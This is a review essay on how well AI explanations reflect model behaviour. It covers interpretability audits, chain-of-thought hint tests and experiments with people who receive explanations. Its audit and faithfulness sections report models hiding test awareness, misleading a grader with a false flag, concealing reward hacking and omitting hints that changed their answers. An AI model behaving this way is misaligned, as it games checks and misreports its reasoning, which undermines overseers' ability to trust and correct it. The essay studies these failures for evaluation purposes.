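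Steering towards "mouse" might just make the word more likely, so the researchers also tried an edit that didn't mention the desired answer. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers then changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. It gave odd numbers more often than it did when steered with a random vector. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the explanation had captured the model's belief about the reward.

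Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affects the choice but dispute that it must be a belief. The edit may have had the same effect as adding an instruction that even numbers are penalised. Small changes to the prompt also altered the behaviour, and the experiment did not appear to replicate on Anthropic's public interface. The test supports a causal link between the edited content and the output, but it is much weaker evidence that the explanation correctly describes what the model does when nobody is steering it.

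Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that the developers recommend treating the text as a source of hypotheses. They object that independent checks are missing where auditors most want the tool, as in cases of deception, where nobody knows the model's real aim. This seems slightly too pessimistic given their own proposal. They suggest editing the claim about the state's role and checking whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score is no evidence for the claim. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and compare its behaviour with what the claim predicts. They could do this without knowing the model's hidden motive, although several motives might predict the same behaviour.

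The paper also recommends that explanations use one field for the content that identifies an activation and another for claims about the activation's role, with untested claims marked as hypotheses. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) makes a related distinction. It audits explanations claim by claim, but explicitly does not use "faithfulness" to mean that the explanations describe the model's later computation.

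Later work has tried to make the text more accurate. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, developed tests of whether the explanations reveal hidden knowledge, show that a hint misled the model, or expose a fabrication the model didn't mention. They improved the results with a set of changes that included using activations from several layers and positions and adding ways to reduce false claims. All the scores rose early in training, but prolonged training made some of them worse, so a rising reconstruction score doesn't reliably show that the tool is getting better at audits.

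### Internal analysis before a model's release

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview and included some of the findings in its system cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's testing. The checks that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe vary considerably.

| Finding suggested by the text | Check |
|---|---|
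| An early Opus 4.6 treated a user writing in English as a Russian speaker | Researchers found training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers |
| Opus 4.6 reported its own answer, 491, instead of a rigged tool's answer, 492 | An attribution graph also indicated that the model had relied on its earlier answer |
| Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so | Researchers steered the model, made the prompts more realistic, and compared tests with ordinary use |
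| Mythos Preview used a forbidden macro and added a false flag to mislead a grader | The researchers studied awareness of grading separately, in the even-number experiment on Opus 4.6 |

Only the finding about tests was checked by intervening directly on the audited model's behaviour in the relevant setting. The training examples are convincing evidence for the language problem because they explain it without relying on the verbaliser. The attribution graph is an independent method, but it estimates causal effects from gradients, and the published account doesn't describe changing a feature to confirm the result, whereas the account of the Dallas case does. For the macro, the model's code shows that the flag was false. The claim that the model meant to mislead a grader depends on the generated text, and an experiment with odd and even numbers on another model adds little support.

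The finding about tests is important because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test could behave differently in use. Anthropic's public announcement *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that the model had detected a test on 26 per cent of problems in a coding benchmark, and in less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as showing awareness if the explanation for any of them mentioned a test. This makes the count sensitive to rare errors. If one explanation in a thousand were wrongly flagged, and the errors were independent, about 5 per cent of responses would be counted. Errors at that rate could not produce the 26 per cent figure, but they could account for some of the lower scores on other tests.

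Fraser-Taliente and colleagues computed a steering direction from the difference between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matched prompt without that statement. Adding the direction made explanations mention tests more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. But the verbaliser was describing activations that the researchers had just shifted towards "testing", so some increase was to be expected whatever the model went on to do. The more realistic prompts, which avoid this problem, lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, though several differences were within the noise. As Šekrst and Geld observe, an activation that responded to artificial-looking prompts would give the same results without representing a belief about being tested.

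The clearest measure of how useful natural language autoencoders are comes from a test with a known answer. Researchers had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. An automated auditor had to discover this motive without seeing the training data. According to Anthropic, the auditor succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the autoencoders and less than 3 per cent of the time without them, even when it had other tools for inspecting the model's internals. That is a real improvement, but most audits still missed the motive. The choice of layer also mattered. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a layer where earlier work had already found a relevant feature, and explanations from autoencoders trained at a later layer did not mention the scoring system. With an ordinary model, auditors would not know in advance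 which layer to choose, and an explanation that mentioned no hidden motive would be weak evidence that there was none.

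## Language models' accounts of their own answers

A lender that uses a language model to assess loan applications can ask the model to explain a refusal. The lender pays for perhaps a hundred extra words of output, and the applicant needs no training to read them. LIME and SHAP have to run a model many times on altered inputs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that the computation such methods require makes them hard to apply to models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Tracing a circuit takes an expert with access to the model's internals. A lender that rents its model over the internet has no such access, but it can still ask the model for reasons.

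However, a well-written explanation is weak evidence that its reasons are right. By the time the model writes the explanation, its input already contains the refusal, and it continues the text one token at a time, just as it did when it answered. A sensible justification is a likely continuation whatever produced the refusal. Free text also has more room for error than a heatmap. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that highlighting can only pick out parts of the input, while a written explanation can go beyond it. A written explanation can therefore describe a method the model didn't use, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's apparently did when it claimed to have carried the 1 in an addition.

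Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a language model has no access to the process that generated its answer. This claim may be too strong, because a transformer can draw on the activations it computed for the question while it writes the explanation. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model uses them to describe its reasons.

### Planting a reason

Suppose a model picks B on a multiple-choice question. Researchers ask again with a cue that points to D, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model now picks D, the cue is very probably the cause, since nothing else in the prompt changed. The researchers then read the explanation to see whether it mentions the professor. Over many questions, they calculate

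$$\text{disclosure rate}=\frac{\text{switches to the hinted option where the explanation acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted option}}.$$

Questions on which the model still answers B don't count, because the hint had no visible effect. Like the watermark on the bird photographs, the hint is a reason that researchers know the model used.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach of adding cues to a prompt and checking whether the model's chain of thought acknowledges them. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they attributed an answer to an authority or arranged the worked examples so that the correct options followed a pattern of positions. The cues shifted the models' answers on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but the chains of thought never mentioned them.

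Earlier language models wrote out their reasoning only when prompted to. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them with six kinds of hint, including a suggested answer, a visual pattern, an answer in the question's metadata, and information that the model should not have had. Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so a long chain is not evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer. Models that were trained further with rewards for exploiting hints acknowledged them less than 2 per cent of the time. *Can We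 Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" and used the hint anyway.

### Results from 2026

Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, or 29 per cent of the hinted runs. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

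Part of the variation comes from the measurement. Young used a program that searches for phrases, followed by a panel of three language models, to decide whether a chain of thought acknowledges a hint. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates of acknowledgment up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The gap between the best and worst models is much larger, but a difference of ten points between two models, or between two studies, means little.

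Some switches may also have happened by chance. If a model would switch to the hinted option in 3 of every 100 repeat runs without a hint, then about a tenth of the 29 switches per 100 would have nothing to do with the hint, and an explanation of those switches that left out the hint would be correct.

The rate also depends on whether the reader sees the chain of thought or only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight models. In 55.4 per cent, the model acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought but not in its final answer, and in 11.8 per cent it acknowledged the hint in neither. Someone who reads only the final answer would learn about the hint in roughly a third of cases. Young found a similar gap and suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress any mention of it. A simpler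 possible explanation is that the final answer omits most of the chain of thought because it is much shorter. Researchers could test these explanations by checking how often the final answer repeats other considerations that made a difference.

Models may also mention some kinds of influence far more readily than others. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, tested on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent. A lender that tested only with obviously improper cues could have far too much confidence in the model's explanations.

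### What a missing hint shows

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint that affected the answer. For example, a hint might lead the model to consider option D first and find an argument for D that it would otherwise have missed. That argument would have helped produce the answer, but the explanation would still be incomplete, because a reader would not learn that the model would have answered differently without the hint.

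Because a model reads its chain of thought before answering, researchers can also test whether the answer depends on it. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut chains short, paraphrased them and inserted mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied considerably between tasks. If a model gives the same answer after a mistake in a crucial step, it probably didn't need that step. If the answer changes, the chain affects it but may still omit another influence. A chain can therefore pass this test and fail one for omitted influences, without either result being wrong.

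To guarantee that the answer depends on the stated reasoning, Lyu and colleagues proposed having the model translate the question into a computer program, which ordinary software then runs. The program produces the answer, but it doesn't show why the model wrote that program and not another. The method also requires a question that can be expressed as a program, and a judgement about a person's character or prospects is difficult to express that way.

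Safety researchers often want to know only whether someone reading a model's chain of thought could notice misbehaviour, a property they call monitorability. This requires less than a complete account of how the model reached its answer. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in its GPT-6 Astra model.

### Predicting the model's other answers

Hint tests become less useful as models improve, because a model that ignores the hint gives researchers no change of answer to study. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a vanishing signal and quotes Anthropic's admission that it had no viable dedicated evaluation of reasoning faithfulness for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Deletion tests also have problems. According to Herrewijnen and colleagues, a language model may still assign a sentiment to a text after researchers delete every word that expressed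 one, and removing a comma can change the model's output.

Mayne and colleagues count an explanation as faithful if reading it helps someone predict the model's answers in similar cases. They turned seven datasets into yes-or-no questions about topics such as heart disease, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas on the road. The model answered each question and explained its answer. The researchers then took a second case from the same dataset. In the medical and business data, this was a person who differed from the first in at most two recorded features. Because the second case was a real record rather than an edited one, it was less likely to combine features in a way the model would never encounter.

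Five other language models acted as observers. Each predicted the model's answer in the second case twice, first knowing only its answer in the first case and then with the explanation as well. If $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the observers' accuracies without and with the explanation, the score is

$$\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0},$$

the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.50 to 82.05 per cent, so the score was $9.55/27.50$, or 34.7 per cent. Put differently, the explanations removed about a third of the observers' errors. A negative score would mean that the observers did better without them.

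Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Every model had a positive score, ranging from 11.0 per cent for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5 per cent for a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, which scored higher than far larger commercial models. At least for the Qwen 3 models, the explanations written for users were more helpful than the chains of thought, which were about five times as long.

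Any reasonable explanation might help an observer, whether or not it came from the model that made the decision. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one written by a model that had given the same answer but belonged to another family.

| Family | Score with the model's own explanation | Score with another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
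| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The model's own explanation did better than an outsider's in every model family. Some of the advantage could come from the model's access to its own chain of thought, but the Gemma 3 models don't write one and still had a small advantage. This is evidence that self-explanations contain some self-knowledge. But the outsider's explanations still achieved 88 to 95 per cent of the same score, so most of what helped the observers was probably reasoning that any capable model would offer for that answer, such as that heart disease is more common in older patients.

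The gain also depends on the observer. The two strongest observers improved by about 5 percentage points and the other three by 11 or 12. Without an explanation, all five predicted too often that the second answer would differ from the first, and the explanations partly corrected this tendency. These results may not apply to human observers, who may start with different tendencies.

The average also includes some poor results. The score was 42.8 per cent on diabetes data but 6.0 per cent on moral dilemmas, where the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored −30.4 per cent. Mayne and colleagues call between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. This definition doesn't require the observers to have been right beforehand, so some of these explanations may have been merely unhelpful.

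At least one explanation was clearly misleading. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that, with equal numbers on each side, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, so that continuing would kill the women, it swerved into the men.

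### How both findings can be true

GPT-5.2's explanations improved predictions on average, but this one omitted gender even though gender changed the decision. The two results are consistent because the two kinds of test average over different cases.

Suppose a lender's model refuses 100 applicants, 95 because of missed payments and 5 because of their postcode, but gives missed payments as the reason every time. An observer reading these explanations would get better at predicting the model's decisions, since missed payments usually matter. A researcher who looked only at the 5 refusals that depended on postcode would find a disclosure rate of zero. Hint tests select cases as this researcher does, because they count only answers that the hint changed.

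A prediction test can also miss an influence that is present in every case. For example, a lender's standing instructions to be strict this month would apply equally to both applicants in a pair. The observer may predict the second decision correctly without knowing about the instructions, so omitting them doesn't lower the explanation's score. A researcher would have to remove the instructions and run the model again to see their effect. A hint test does this for one chosen cue, but it doesn't test whether the rest of the explanation is right.

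A developer choosing between models can reasonably use an average score, but the score is much less useful to one of the five applicants with the wrong postcode, whose letter is false even though the explanations scored well on average.

### Removing an object from a photograph

In September 2026, *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* applied a related test to models that answer questions about images. An image editor removed one object, such as a backpack, and each of eight open models answered the question for both versions and explained its answers. The researchers measured the shift in answer probabilities as half the sum of the absolute changes. If the probabilities of three answers go from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the shift is 0.3. They calculated the correlation between the size of this shift and whether either explanation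 mentioned the object. If explanations reflect what influenced the answer, they should mention objects with large effects more often.

The correlations were low. They averaged 0.303 on one dataset and 0.264 on the other when the models answered first and explained afterwards, and 0.200 and 0.129 when the models wrote their reasoning before answering. All eight models had higher correlations on both datasets when they explained afterwards. This is surprising if we expect reasoning written before an answer to be closer to the answer's cause.

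A control experiment suggests some caution about that comparison. The researchers told the editor to reproduce 500 images without removing anything, and gave the results to one of the models. When the model answered first, the average shift was 0.035, compared with 0.096 when the editor had removed an object. When it reasoned first, the figures were 0.079 and 0.138, so the shift with nothing removed was more than half as large as the shift with an object removed. Such random variation lowers a correlation even if the explanations are just as good, so it may account for some of the gap between the two orders. The experiment also used visible reasoning that the researchers had prompted, not the longer chains that reasoning models produce by default.

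A simpler score would have hidden the problem because it counts an explanation as a failure only if removing an object changes the model's top answer and the explanation doesn't mention that object. Few removals changed the top answer, so the models scored between 0.858 and 0.960 no matter how often their explanations ignored objects with smaller effects.

### Arguments and narrators

Herrewijnen and colleagues respond to such results by proposing different uses for the text. They describe self-explanations as highly plausible, questionably faithful and potentially highly actionable, meaning that they can help people make decisions. But they also state that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so the proposal depends on whether the reader treats the text as an argument or as an account of what influenced the model. A loan officer can treat it as an argument and check it against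 the file. If the missed payments are real and serious, they are a reason to refuse whether or not they influenced the model. However, a refusal letter states what influenced the decision, and a good argument for refusing doesn't establish that.

They also propose letting a language model translate the output of another explanation method into plain language. They warn that the translation can add or distort claims, and recommend restrictive prompts, fixed templates and a verification step. Their paper doesn't test these safeguards, but a study from October 2026 tries something close to all three.

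*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) describes models trained to predict whether people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease within 36 months. Clinics often lack some of the expensive inputs, such as brain scans or spinal fluid tests. Kamalov hid every combination of four kinds of test from the complete records of 307 people, calculated Shapley values for the resulting predictions, and had language models describe the values for a doctor. Errors can enter when the attribution method assigns credit to the inputs or when the language model describes that credit.

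The Shapley values gave 12 to 23 per cent of the total credit to tests that the model hadn't seen, and 28 to 45 per cent when all four were missing. Kamalov calls this phantom attribution and considers it unfaithful. But if the program fills in an average scan result, the model calculates with that number, just as the sorting model used the empty belt, so the credit may describe the model accurately. It isn't evidence about the patient, however. The amount also depends on the reference. When Kamalov filled the gaps with averages and compared the prediction with that for an all-average patient, the phantom credit was exactly zero. With a sample of real patients as the reference, it was 18 per cent.

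Three small open-weight language models and Claude Sonnet 5.5 then wrote 51,200 reports under four sets of instructions. The table shows how often they pointed out that a test was missing, and how often they were right when they claimed that having the test would or would not change the prediction by at least 10 percentage points.

| Instructions | Missing tests named, open models | Missing tests named, Sonnet 5.5 | Claims about a missing test correct, open models | Claims about a missing test correct, Sonnet 5.5 |
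|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions only, no mention of gaps | 47.9% | 90.0% | 38.7% | 16.8% |
| Prompt lists the missing tests | 88.1% | 88.2% | 26.8% | 6.3% |
| Fixed template | 84.8% | 94.5% | 40.5% | 81.5% |
| Template plus verification | 83.6% | 95.2% | 69.4% | 99.9% |

Listing the missing tests helped the open models a great deal. It also cut the share of their claims that cited a missing test as evidence, from 2.1 to 0.1 per cent. But it sometimes led the smallest model to say a test was missing when the patient had had it.

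The claims about what a missing test would change are less impressive than the table suggests. Across all four sets of instructions, restoring the test changed the prediction in about 17 per cent of the cases for which Sonnet 5.5 made a claim. A narrator that always wrote "no change" would therefore have been right about 83 per cent of the time, slightly more often than Sonnet 5.5 with the template. For the open models' cases, the same narrator would have been right 74 per cent of the time, more often than those models were even after verification.

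Errors in the attributions also carried over into the reports. Kamalov estimates that raising phantom attribution from none of the credit to all of it would double the odds that a claim cites a missing test as evidence. On that estimate, an increase from 0 to 20 per cent would raise the odds by only about 15 per cent. The number of missing tests and the choice of instructions had much larger effects.

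Verification did not reduce another common mistake, which was misstating whether a feature raised or lowered the risk. About one in eight of the open models' statements about direction contradicted the attributions, and the rate was nearly the same under all four sets of instructions. The rule-based checker found only 120 statements about direction or ranking in a sample where a language model judge found 8,615 about direction. Sonnet 5.5 made almost no such mistakes according to the judges, which were also Claude models. A physician reviewed 50 reports by the open models and found a wrong direction or a false statement about the patient in 27 of them.

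The 99.9 per cent for Sonnet 5.5 may be the hardest result to reproduce in a clinic. The checker verified each claim about a missing test by putting the patient's real result back into the model, and it returned wrong claims for correction. Kamalov could do this because the patients had taken the tests, but a clinic has no result to put back if the patient has never had the test. The clinic could try a range of plausible results and report how often the prediction changes, but the narrator would then describe an estimate that nobody could check until the patient had the test.

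## Experiments with people who receive explanations

A physician checked some of Kamalov's dementia reports for errors, but that doesn't show whether a report helps a doctor care for a patient. To find out, researchers have to give explanations to some people and not others, then measure whether the readers trust the model more, can predict its outputs, or make better decisions with its help. Studies often measure one of these outcomes and draw conclusions about another.

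The outcomes can move in opposite directions. A loan officer who trusts a model more will probably accept more of its advice, including incorrect advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. How often people agree with an AI doesn't measure either, because the same rate of agreement can come from accepting correct or incorrect advice.

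### Trust in an imagined ruling

In a study by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin, 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reports that confidence in the reliability of the process was 2.82 on a seven-point scale without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional trust was 2.72 without an explanation and 3.60 with one. The intention to appeal was 5.26 among people who got no explanation, 4.46 among those who read how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation.

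The effects are substantial, but the ruling was imaginary and the published account mentions no working AI system. The explanations therefore did not describe a real model, accurately or inaccurately, and the experiment cannot show that people trust accurate explanations more than inaccurate ones. A general description of the AI reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as an explanation of the particular recommendation did. Feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the relationship between explanations and trust, and people can also feel respected when an explanation is false.

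Appeals allow courts to correct wrong rulings, though courts might still welcome fewer of them. To judge whether the explanations helped, we would need to know whether people became less willing to appeal against sound rulings, unsound ones or both.

People who have lost a real case may also react differently. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of the effects on people whose own cases had gone through an AI-assisted process in a UK justice setting. The outcome of the case may matter more to them than the explanation. In an online experiment that Pfeuffer co-authored, 929 people judged AI systems that allocated resources. The outcomes were either favourable or unfavourable, and there were three levels of transparency. A favourable outcome was the strongest predictor of trust and perceived fairness.

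In 2019, Eiband and colleagues tested whether the content of an explanation matters for trust. They gave 30 people a prototype that recommended food, with either a real explanation, an empty one that conveyed nothing about how the prototype worked, or none. People trusted the prototype about as much with the empty explanation as with the real one. With about ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference, but unlike the Dublin study, it compared real explanations with empty ones.

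### Predicting what the model will do

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its outputs. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested this with 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

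In the first kind of test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In the second kind, they saw an input and the model's output and predicted the output for an altered version of the input, first without and then with an explanation of the original output. Hase and Bansal chose cases so that the model was wrong half the time, which kept students from succeeding by working out the correct answer themselves.

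LIME raised the students' accuracy on the income data by 11.3 percentage points, from about 71 per cent (95 per cent interval 2.4 to 20.1). On film reviews it added only 1.0 point (interval −8.6 to 10.6). On the measure that Mayne and colleagues later used for language models, LIME removed about 38 per cent of the students' errors on the income data and about 3 per cent on the reviews.

The only other clear gain was 9.5 points in the test with altered inputs, from a model that explains each prediction by showing a similar known case. Anchors, paths to a counterfactual and a combination of all four methods produced no clear improvement. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, grouping the results first by type of data and then by type of test. If no explanation had any effect, we would still expect about one of the 20 to pass the usual 5 per cent threshold, and two did. The evidence that these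 methods help people predict a model is therefore fairly weak, though the intervals are wide and the study may have been too small to detect useful effects.

One of the film reviews shows how an explanation can fail. The model rated a review of a "bittersweet" film positive, and the anchor explanation gave that one word as the reason. In the altered review, "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and several other words were also different. The anchor's rule no longer applied, so it could not help students predict that the output would become negative.

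The students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". On the income data, the combined explanation had the second-highest average rating, 5.10, but improved predictions by only 0.3 points. For film reviews, raising a rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and 5.2 points. Hase and Bansal caution that their results don't rule out a relationship between ratings and accuracy. Still, a developer who asks users whether an explanation was helpful may learn very little about whether it helped them understand the model.

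People with more training can also misread explanations. In 2020, Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use either SHAP or a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they had replaced some high earners' ages with the average, 38, which made the model's predictions jump at that age. Some participants used the plots to rationalise suspicious patterns instead of investigating them. In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, few could accurately describe what the plots showed. A more faithful explanation would not have prevented the mistake with the additive model, because its curves are the model itself.

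### A readable model and its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, avoided the question of whether an explanation is faithful by showing people the model's own formula. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some saw a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Half of each group could see the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and half saw only the inputs and the prediction. Everyone judged the same apartments, and the two models predicted the same prices for nearly all of them, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

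In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. The published test statistics imply that their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations lower than that of the other groups with a model, a large difference. People who saw all eight weights of the eight-feature model did worst. Their formula was just as exact but too long to keep in mind.

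Being better able to predict the model's output did not lead people to use the model better. People who saw the two-feature formula said they were slightly more confident in the model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Yet the two groups' estimates were equally far from the model's predictions. On ordinary apartments, people in every group would have done better on average by copying the model's prediction than by adjusting it.

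To see whether people noticed errors, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues added an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's price, which was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The difference was small in the first experiment, about 0.2 standard deviations, and was about 0.3 when the researchers repeated it with typical US prices.

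This is surprising because the weight on bathrooms was on the screen, and anyone who thought about it could see the problem. The researchers suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the odd layout. In a third experiment, people wrote down their own price before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In a fourth, some people saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning made people more willing to depart from the model, whichever presentation they saw. On the most extreme apartment, it reduced the disadvantage of seeing the weights from about 0.35 standard deviations to 0.16, which was no longer statistically significant.

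Distraction could explain these results, but the warning may also have worked by telling people where the model was wrong. A bank can give such a warning only for applications it already recognises as unusual. It could more easily ask loan officers to record their own judgement first, although one experiment that found no difference is only modest support for that policy.

### Good advice and bad advice

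Overall accuracy alone can hide how an explanation affects decisions when the model is wrong. Suppose a model gives the right advice on 80 of 100 loan applications, and an officer follows 70 per cent of both the right and the wrong advice. After the bank adds a persuasive explanation, the officer follows 90 per cent of both. Each application has only two possible decisions, so overriding wrong advice always produces the right decision.

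| Officer's correct decisions | Follows 70% of advice | Follows 90% of advice |
|---|---|---|
| When the model is right (80 cases) | 56 | 72 |
| When the model is wrong (20 cases) | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 62 | 74 |

With the explanation, the officer makes better decisions overall but is no better at telling good advice from bad, and catches 2 of the model's 20 mistakes instead of 6. If the bank employs the officer to catch those mistakes, the explanation has made the officer less useful. A study that published only the totals would show the overall improvement but not the drop in mistakes caught.

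A preregistered experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), measured how often people followed correct advice or overrode incorrect advice from an AI that combined several kinds of input. They did so in 61.8 per cent of cases when they saw only the overall recommendation, 63.9 per cent when they also got a written explanation, 63.1 per cent when they saw a separate recommendation for each kind of input, and 66.9 per cent when they got both the explanation and the separate recommendations. The explanations seem to have helped a little, but people would have done better by always accepting the AI's recommendation, which was right 75 per cent of the time. When they overrode the AI, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

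Even without explanations, people find it hard to tell when an AI is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which confidence was low. People who saw the model's two leading answers adopted its suggestion 77.0 per cent of the time when it was right and 61.0 per cent when it was wrong. An explanation that helped them judge the advice would widen this gap. If an explanation raised both figures equally, people would follow the model more often without being better at telling when it was wrong.

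In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians recognise a bad model. They gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, such as one that favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which for the biased models highlighted parts of the image irrelevant to the diagnosis.

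Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. Predictions from the ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heatmaps. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with heatmaps. The heatmaps reduced the loss by about 2.3 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have had a useful benefit, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI. Few clinicians in this study seem to have discounted a prediction because its heatmap looked strange, although many regulators and hospitals hope that doctors will do so.

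The type of explanation can matter too. In a 2024 study in *Radiology*, Prinster and colleagues asked 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, to diagnose chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. The advice came with either a box around the relevant part of the image or a set of similar images from earlier cases. When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8 per cent of the time with the boxes and 85.3 per cent with the similar images. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6 and 26.1 per cent. Physicians also accepted the advice more quickly with the boxes, whether or not it was right. The boxes were better if the AI was usually right, but they didn't help physicians spot its mistakes any better than the similar images did. Every physician received an explanation with the advice, so the study doesn't show that either format is better than no explanation.

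*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment that did make that comparison. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans first without AI, then with its prediction, and finally with a saliency map as well. Accuracy rose from 82.5 per cent to 87.7 with the prediction and 88.5 with the map. The last increase was not statistically significant. If every surgeon read every scan, it corresponds to about seven more correct readings out of 875. Because the map always came last, the surgeons had also had more practice by then, which should have made the map look more helpful than it was.

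Some positive results come from studies that left out wrong advice. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, a mock-up algorithm gave correct advice in every case. Anything that made participants agree with the advice more often would therefore have improved their accuracy, including an explanation with no useful content. The researchers acknowledge that incorrect advice could have different effects.

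### Averages over hundreds of experiments

Because tasks and formats vary so much, any single experiment may be unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' $g$, the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone ($g=0.64$), but worse than the better of the two working alone ($g=-0.23$). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work.

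The relative skill of people and AI made a large difference to how well they did together. In one study that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people working alone identified fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy, the AI reached 73 per cent, and the two together reached 69 per cent. On photographs of birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI scored 73 per cent, and together they scored 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, explanations may be least effective for the people who most need help.

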